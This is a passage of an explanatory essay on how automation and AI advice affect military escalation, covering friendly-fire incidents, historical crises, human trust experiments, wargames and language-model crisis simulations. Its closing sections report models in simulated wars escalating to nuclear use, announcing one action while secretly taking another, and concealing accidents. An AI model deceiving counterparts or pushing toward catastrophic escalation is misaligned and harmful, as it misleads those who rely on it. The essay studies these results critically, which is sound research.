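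Training had also narrowed the crews' skills. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile. The two mistaken engagements occurred in only about one in 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements, or 18%. As with the nuclear alarms, a small error rate produced a large share of false targets because real attacks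 were so rare.

### Opposite mistakes

The Vincennes crew believed each other when they should have checked the computer. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake, trusting the computer when they should have looked for reasons to doubt it. Advice to rely more on displays, based only on the Vincennes, would have been bad for the crew that shot down the Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, a description that also fits the Vincennes.

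An independent check was available in both cases, but neither crew got it in time. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. With better links to headquarters, the Patriot battery could have learned that the Tornado was probably friendly. Sharing such information seems more promising than telling crews to trust machines either more or less, provided it arrives within the minute or so they have to decide.

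### When the victim is a rival

The Patriots hit allies, so there was no danger of retaliation. The Vincennes shot down a rival's airliner during a naval battle, but this did not start a wider war. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the Americans agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Weakness probably explains much of Iran's restraint. It was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq, had lost several ships to the US Navy in April, and accepted a ceasefire two weeks after the shootdown. President Reagan's spokesman blamed the accident on the Iran-Iraq war and hoped the war was almost over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

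On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. It flew for about seven minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 km inside the country, where it damaged property but killed nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. In August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

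Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. Its air force had tracked a single missile with no warhead, which was unlikely to be the start of a war. The two armies had also been observing a ceasefire in Kashmir for a year. India's silence is hard to excuse, because the two countries have hotlines for this kind of emergency, which Pakistan complained India had not used.

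Governments have found it easier to tolerate the loss of a drone. Iran deliberately shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, claiming that the drone had entered its airspace, which the Americans denied. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have hit a nearby American patrol plane with 35 people on board but had chosen not to. President Trump suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" might have fired by mistake, which gave both governments a way to treat the incident as less than an act of war. He called off the air strike but reportedly retaliated without killing anyone, by approving a cyber attack on the computers that controlled Iranian missiles.

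On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one of them struck its propeller, so the American operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. American officials said that the harassment was deliberate but the collision probably wasn't. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone the next day, and the Americans released the drone's video the day after that. American drone flights continued, reportedly on routes further from Russian-held territory.

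Nobody died in either drone case, and each government had other reasons to avoid a war. Wargames have produced similar restraint, but there are too few real cases to prove that the lack of a crew on board was the reason. As a rough comparison, the American response to Iran was much harsher after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor in December 2019. Within days the United States had bombed an Iranian-backed militia and killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general.

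Iran fired missiles at American bases in response and waited for a counterattack. That night one of its air-defence crews mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had lost contact with his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the operator was expecting an attack. Accidents are therefore more likely during a crisis, which is also when an accident with a foreign victim would be hardest to explain.

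### The railway timetables of 1914

Even if accidents rarely start wars, military plans might do so by forcing leaders to act quickly. The usual example is the First World War. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the railway schedules for mobilisation took the decision to go to war away from the politicians. To mobilise, a country had to call up millions of reservists and move them to the front on thousands of trains, in an order its staff had worked out years before. A country that started late risked facing an army already in place.

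Germany's mobilisation schedule was the most dangerous. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, so it planned to defeat France within about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready. German troops therefore had to enter Belgium and seize the fortress city of Liège in the first days. Other armies could mobilise and wait at the border, but Germany could not get ready without attacking. Much the same was true of the Patriot batteries on 2 April 2003.

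Events in late July and early August seem to fit Taylor's account. On 29 July the tsar approved a general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation, aimed only at Austria-Hungary, would wreck the schedule for a full one, and the next day he gave in and ordered the general mobilisation. On 1 August the emperor, briefly hoping that Britain and France would stay out, asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The staff had stopped updating its plan for a purely eastern war in 1913.

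The American historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed this account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He argued that people in government widely understood that a general mobilisation meant war, so the leaders did not stumble into it through ignorance of their own plans. On 29 July Germany had explicitly warned Russia that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilise too. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed the tsar to go ahead with general mobilisation because he had concluded that war was coming anyway. The tsar's hesitation shows that he understood the choice. On this reading, the generals influenced the politicians but did not take over from them.

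Trachtenberg has the stronger argument about what leaders knew, at least in Russia. It is less clear how much the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew about his army's plan. Some historians believe that he did not learn about the attack on Liège until 31 July. Even a leader who understands the choice may have fewer options than he would like. The emperor could have refused to fight, but he couldn't get the limited war he asked for because of decisions his staff had made in peacetime. If a government writes rules for fast weapons in advance, its leaders could likewise be fully informed and still have no option that suits the crisis.

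### How often fear has started a war

The political scientist Dan Reiter tested the wider fear in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He looked for pre-emptive wars, which he defined as wars that break out mainly because the attacker expects to be attacked soon. This excludes preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it fears growing weaker over years. He took his list of interstate wars from a standard dataset of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

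Of the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980, Reiter classified three (about 4%) as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. One reason he gave for their rarity is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of its allies and its own public, so leaders often prefer to wait even if waiting is militarily worse. Schelling's first-strike game leaves out this political penalty. Including it would raise the threshold for attacking.

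This is the best evidence that the reciprocal fear of attack is rarely enough to cause a war. But Reiter's figure is the share of wars that were pre-emptive, and a government in a crisis needs to know the share of crises that lead to pre-emptive war. Three such wars since 1816 would be a rate of 30% if leaders had seriously feared an imminent attack ten times, but only 1% if they had feared one 300 times. His count also gives the First World War, which killed roughly nine million soldiers, the same weight as a border war that killed 1,000. And his categories don't cover accidents in which a government retaliates for an attack that never happened, because retaliation isn't pre-emption.

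The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey was more sceptical of accidental war than Reiter. He argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments choose to fight, though they usually do not intend the war to be as long and costly as it turns out to be. Cases in which leaders chose war after misreading an accident or a sensor fit his argument less easily.

In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, and many Americans blamed Spain. The two countries were at war by April. A US Navy study concluded in 1976 that the cause was probably a fire in the ship's coal bunker. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack, based on radar and sonar contacts that were almost certainly false. The United States bombed North Vietnam within a day, and Congress authorised President Johnson to use force within a week.

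Neither mistake was enough by itself to cause a war. Spain and the United States were already in a bitter dispute over Cuba, and Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution months before. An accident seems most dangerous when it gives a reason to fight to a government already inclined to do so. This helps explain why India's missile had so little effect. It also makes the peaceful outcomes of recent decades a poor guide to a worse crisis.

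### Luck in the Cuban missile crisis

A low rate of accidental war is less comforting with nuclear weapons, because a single nuclear war could end civilization. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one until now. The absence of nuclear war so far therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, which would give about a 40% chance of nuclear war over the next 50 years.

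The best evidence that luck mattered comes from 27 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but he decided to wait. The same day, another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The next day, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

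Meanwhile, American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew apparently hadn't received the American notice explaining the signals. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied, before another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners remembered the episode as less dramatic, so the evidence for the popular claim that Arkhipov saved the world is thin.

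The main reason to doubt that any of these incidents would have led straight to nuclear war is that Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out. The death of a pilot did not compel Kennedy to escalate, just as the deaths of 290 passengers did not compel Iran to. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled or even knew about everything that could have gone wrong that day, and both depended on the judgement of junior officers they had never met.

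The governments that held back also had time to decide. Kennedy could wait overnight without attacking the missile site, and by the next morning Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Pakistan waited two days for India's explanation, and Trump had most of a day between the loss of the Global Hawk and his decision not to bomb. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries made their fatal mistakes within minutes.

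Even with faster targeting software, a government that has lost a drone can wait until the next day to respond. The danger is greater if ships and missile units return fire automatically, or if leaders believe their own weapons will be destroyed if they wait. India and Pakistan came closer to that situation in May 2025, when they fought for four days and India fired cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that his country had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether one of them, a BrahMos, carried a nuclear warhead. He may have been exaggerating for political effect. The missile that India fired by accident in 2022 was also widely reported to be a BrahMos.

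## Experiments and wargames with human players

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries faced confusing displays, narrow training and real danger all at once, so nobody can say exactly how much their trust or distrust of machines contributed. Experimenters can change one factor at a time. Some have asked people to make a judgement, given them a machine's advice, and recorded whether they changed their minds. Others run wargames, in which teams play governments in an invented crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say such games are valuable because they put human players in complex situations for which there is little real-world data. Nuclear crises are one example.

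### Identifying an aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

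People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge. If they are right, an officer who has taken one short course on AI may trust it more readily than one who has taken none.

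The differences are modest, though. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 background scale, so the fall at the top of the scale depends on relatively few people. Changing an answer also isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

Taking advice was often sensible for these participants. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to an adviser. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Knowledge of AI also seemed to help the weaker participants choose when to change their answers. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

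Participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser had finished its training. They preferred the AI only when both were still in training. So an officer who accepts bad advice from software might also have accepted it from a colleague.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

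The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as the civilians did. They made this mistake in 3.9% of the rounds in which the AI advised them, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and the mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

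The two groups rejected good advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

That conclusion is doubtful because the study counted anyone who received correct advice and didn't change their answer as rejecting it. The totals suggest that this includes people who had been right the first time. The cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of them, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. People who handled wrong advice so well are unlikely to have ignored nearly all the correct advice. They had got 77% of their practice rounds right, so most of them probably already agreed with it.

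The lower rate of automation bias is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that military training works. The cadets were already better at the task (the civilians got only 52% of practice rounds right), although the difference in automation bias remained after statistical adjustment for this. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. They all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause. A stronger test would give AI training to a randomly chosen half of a class and compare the two halves.

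In one result that suggests good judgement, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had finished its testing as for one that had not. Whether the adviser had finished testing made almost no difference to the young civilians. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to think that AI has many useful applications, but less likely to think that it is more accurate than people.

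The results from cadets may not apply to commanders. The cadets' average age was under 23, and each worked alone and not under fire. On the Vincennes, one operator's mistake spread because his colleagues believed him, and a test of individuals can't reproduce that. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams, and with older officers and sergeants.

The test also left out errors of omission, in which a person misses a threat because the software raised no alarm. Its adviser was often wrong, whereas the software that armies buy should usually be right. An officer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

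### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each photograph that marked enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

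The robot's opinion was random. It said at the start that it could make mistakes, but the participants didn't know that its opinion was random, and nobody told them whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment once in a laboratory and once online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 | 423 |
| **First identification correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
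| **Identification reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Decision to fire or hold fire reversed when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Final identification correct when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers after a disagreement with the robot were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications in response to a talking humanoid and 65.1% in response to a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text.

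Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, but the participants had little way of knowing that the AI was unreliable. If a person is right 72% of the time and assumes that the robot is right 80% of the time, then by that assumption the robot has a 61% chance of being right when they disagree, so switching makes sense. Two such partners would disagree in four or five of 12 rounds. The robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference. If the robot had been good at the task, the same willingness to switch would have improved the participants' accuracy.

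The experiment mainly shows what happens when people are unsure, cannot check the answer and do not know how accurate the machine is. This is still a serious warning, because an army could easily put its officers in the same position by giving them software without telling them its error rates.

The chance to check probably explains much of the difference between this experiment and the one at West Point. People in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, whereas in the drone task the evidence was no longer available when the robot spoke. The two rates have different denominators, because wrong advice about an aircraft sometimes agreed with a wrong first answer. But even doubling the civilians' 18.2% to allow for this would leave it well below the share who gave way to the robot. Giving analysts another look at the drone video might therefore do more good than telling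 them to be sceptical.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, which clearly wasn't enough to prevent its influence. Officers who use targeting software may be influenced even more, because a system like Maven labels a vehicle before the analyst has formed an opinion.

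Moral advice seems to meet more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, but few people would say they follow anything blindly, and Holbrook's participants might well have given similar explanations.

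More human involvement is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than even an excellent pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can make that rule because it has observed a great many launches, but no military has comparable experience of using AI to judge an enemy's intentions in a crisis.

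### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

A person who accepts a wrong label makes a mistake about one target. Automation could also change what leaders threaten in a crisis and how they respond to threats, even if every machine works correctly.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing about AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics and neglects AI's possible advantages in bargaining. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine whether AI could provide one such advantage by making nuclear threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because the leader who makes it would probably die too. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader can't back out.

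*Out of the Loop* (2025) tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats, using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, while others read that people would decide or were not told. Automating the threat could make respondents find it more credible and become more willing to back down.

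Serving politicians rarely take part in experiments like this, and their participation is valuable. But they answered a questionnaire without advisers, allies or intelligence reports, and the text presented the Russian system as fact. A real government would have to decide whether to believe that the system existed.

Automation can also make a threat both more effective and more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opponent backs down from an ordinary threat half the time, and there is a 5% chance of nuclear war when it doesn't. The overall risk of war is 2.5%. If automating the threat makes the opponent back down 60% of the time but raises the chance of war to 20% when it doesn't, the overall risk is 8%. A leader might be tempted by such a system because the threat succeeds more often, even though it makes everybody less safe. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves regard such systems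 as extremely dangerous.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

The real drone losses had too many possible explanations to show whether the lack of a crew mattered, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Separate groups of national security professionals played through the same crisis, but the aircraft involved was a drone in some groups and had a crew in others. The groups with drones showed more restraint. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and attributes it to both calculation and emotion.

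This is better evidence than the real incidents, because the crises were otherwise alike. It supports the view that losing machines makes retaliation less likely, at least after a single loss. It doesn't show that drones make war less likely overall, because governments may lose more of them. Lin-Greenberg's drones also had human pilots on the ground. Unmanned aircraft can reduce the pressure to retaliate without anyone giving up control, so his results don't support letting machines choose their own targets.

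RAND ran a game involving machines with more freedom. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, in a future where AI and autonomous weapons are widespread. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. Some changed the level of autonomy to show resolve, much as Schwartz and Horowitz's theory would predict. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

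Wong and colleagues also concluded that forces with people aboard may deter better than unmanned ones. Lin-Greenberg's finding helps explain why. An enemy that expects a mild response to sinking an unmanned boat has less reason not to attack it, while sinking a ship with 300 sailors would almost certainly bring retaliation. Restraint after an attack calms the crisis, but expecting that restraint could make an enemy more likely to attack.

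The RAND game shows that the flash skirmish described in theory can happen to people who are trying to avoid it. But it was a single game, and Wong and colleagues decided how quickly the imaginary machines would react. If the machines had been slower, the same players might have kept control.

### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, devised a game in 2018 about a fast-moving nuclear crisis. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, it had been played 115 times, by players including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer analysed the results for 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023).

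The game involved a country on the brink of war with a nuclear rival. Some teams learned they had a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's nuclear command and control, and some learned their own system was vulnerable to such an attack. Researchers could separate the effects of confidence and fear by comparing the teams.

Teams that knew their command system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, although the theory of surprise attack suggests they might. This counts against the simplest version of Acton's worry about threatened command systems, but the players were in no real danger. The vulnerability did encourage some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it, much as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter.

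Confidence was the bigger problem. Teams with the cyber weapon became more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces, apparently because they thought the weapon would protect them from retaliation. According to Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, players were told that the extent and duration of the weapon's effects were unclear, but they "wished away the uncertainty". Players with little knowledge of nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the weapon.

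In terms of the first-strike game, these players lowered their threshold for striking first because they believed the cyber weapon had reduced their losses from doing so. Leaders could do the same if a salesman or an eager general exaggerated how well a new AI system could find missile launchers. Schneider thinks that AI may inspire the same overconfidence, partly because chatbots tend to sound certain. Her inference is reasonable, but her game was about a cyber weapon.

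The game also put players in what Schneider calls a no-win situation, with no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy. People in that position will try whatever is new. The number of nuclear attacks in the game is therefore weak evidence of how often real leaders would launch one. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for a way out and found it. The comparison between teams is more reliable, because all of them faced the same situation and only some had the cyber weapon.

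### An AI-enabled defence in the Taiwan Strait

Schneider's group has since run a game about AI. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists. The players took the roles of the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan.

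A Chinese naval commander asks the players for permission to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, and can tell friend from foe and fire faster than any officer. The system has not been used in combat, but it has reached 95% accuracy in tests. At that rate, it would have a 64% chance of misidentifying at least one of 20 ships and aircraft.

Keating's team and all the other groups turned the system on but kept a human in the loop, and they stuck to that decision however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew, and the two countries came close to war.

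Only the players' decision is evidence of how people behave. The designers had written the malfunction into the script, so the players' safeguard could not have prevented it, and the game can't show how likely such a failure would be. The game might be a good way to teach officials that approval rules can fail. The Hoover Institution held a public panel in October 2025 that discussed how AI could stabilise a crisis between the United States and China as well as escalate it, but in the game that Keating played, the system mainly affected events by firing at the wrong moment.

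The unanimous choice of a human in the loop is encouraging, but in the RAND game some players gave their machines more autonomy to look determined. The two groups faced different choices. Keating's team was considering an untested system that might start a war by mistake, and nothing in his account suggests that the Americans would have been impressed to learn it was unsupervised. The RAND players could use the level of autonomy to send the other side a message. Leaders may therefore be more cautious about autonomy when they think of it as a tool than when they think of it as a way to threaten an opponent.

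The players in Washington also made their choice over coffee and bagels, with time to discuss it. A captain who has just lost a ship to a missile and sees another coming would feel much more pressure to let the machine fire. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy, which suggests that people take simulated killing seriously. But the participants had no reason to fear for their lives, and such fear might make people either trust a machine more or become more determined to keep control of it.

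### Too few games

Even a realistic crisis game is hard to learn from if researchers play it only a few times. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) argues that most wargames that claim to be analytical have too few runs, too many uncontrolled differences and no adequate baseline for comparison. This is largely because a serious game takes a day or more to play, and players such as former ministers have little time.

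Testing whether automation makes war more likely takes many games. Suppose automation doubled the chance that a certain crisis ended in war, from 20% to 40%. Researchers would need about 160 games, half with automation and half without, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Schneider's 115 games, an unusually large number, are too few. A single game like RAND's could end in war or peace for reasons unrelated to the machines, such as one unusually aggressive player.

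The advice experiments don't have this problem, because a single participant can judge ten aircraft in 12 minutes. They can measure small differences precisely, but only for small decisions. Nobody has combined the two approaches by putting experienced military staffs through the same crisis dozens of times and giving only some of them real decision-support software. Until somebody does, the evidence on how individuals handle a machine's advice will remain much stronger than the evidence on how governments would handle it.

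## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

Language models can play the same crisis many more times than former ministers can, and researchers can make the models write down their reasons before every move. The results are weak evidence of how leaders would behave, but better evidence of the advice such a model might give them.

### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations over 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in a peaceful scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyber attack.

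All five models built up their nations' armed forces. In some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear weapon, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely did. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm. One explanation in its output included the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

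In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect differences between the people they were meant to play. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

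### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to see how trust and reputation develop over a series of decisions. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

The models led two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and Beta had 347, but Beta had a much larger army. The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

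Each turn had three stages. The model first reflected on the situation, how far it could trust its opponent and how good its own predictions had been. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, then saw each other's moves and could compare them with the announcements.

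The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from Herman Kahn's. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they were before the crisis. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to score them.

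Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The program told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the resulting action.

### What the models did

At least one side used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by Gemini's deliberate choice and twice by accident.

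Opponents seldom backed down under nuclear pressure. Payne counted 268 nuclear steps that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but the 268 steps include announcements and threats. The rate after actual use was lower, at 18% in Payne's main text and 14% (four of 28 cases) in a table in his appendix. These rates don't prove that nuclear steps had no effect, because that would require comparing them with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves.

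No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne concludes that the models reduced their level of violence but never accommodated an opponent or withdrew. However, the models chose to return all their forces to their original positions 45 times, in about 7% of their moves. In a real crisis that would be a large step towards peace, and the Cuban missile crisis ended with a similar step.

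GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, the side holding more territory at turn 15 would win all the disputed mineral rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won.

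The win rates alone are weak evidence. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2 would have won six of the 12 games regardless, chance would split those wins this unevenly about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is stronger evidence. But the scenarios with deadlines also tended to describe graver threats, such as an imminent nuclear attack, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two.

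### An accident that looked deliberate

In a game between GPT-5.2 and Claude, the simulation program moved one of Claude's early actions higher up the escalation ladder than Claude had chosen. GPT-5.2 received only the resulting action and Claude's milder announcement. On turn 5 it wrote that its opponent had already introduced limited nuclear use, showed a "consistent escalation bias" and gave unreliable signals. It attributed the mismatch between announcement and action to Claude's character and did not mention that something might have gone wrong.

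Payne compares this to the common human error of attributing other people's actions to their intentions and overlooking their circumstances. Jervis found similar misreadings between governments. But GPT-5.2's inference was reasonable. Over the whole tournament, Claude went beyond what it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions on the middle and upper rungs. If accidents affected about 10% of those actions, they could explain at most about one in six of the gaps. Regular deception also makes it harder to convince an opponent that a real accident was unintended.

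Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an action had been unintended. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent might now think it unpredictable, and treated this as an opportunity. By contrast, when India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, it admitted the error after two days.

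The program imposed these accidents at random, but some accounts of the study attribute them to the models. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that in 86% of the games the models chose actions that went beyond what their own reasoning supported. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one case it had chosen several battlefield strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets, and the program turned them into an attack on cities.

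That doesn't make GPT-5.2's choice safe. An accident that moves a conflict up three rungs is only embarrassing near the bottom of the ladder, but from the battlefield strikes it would reach the top.

### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

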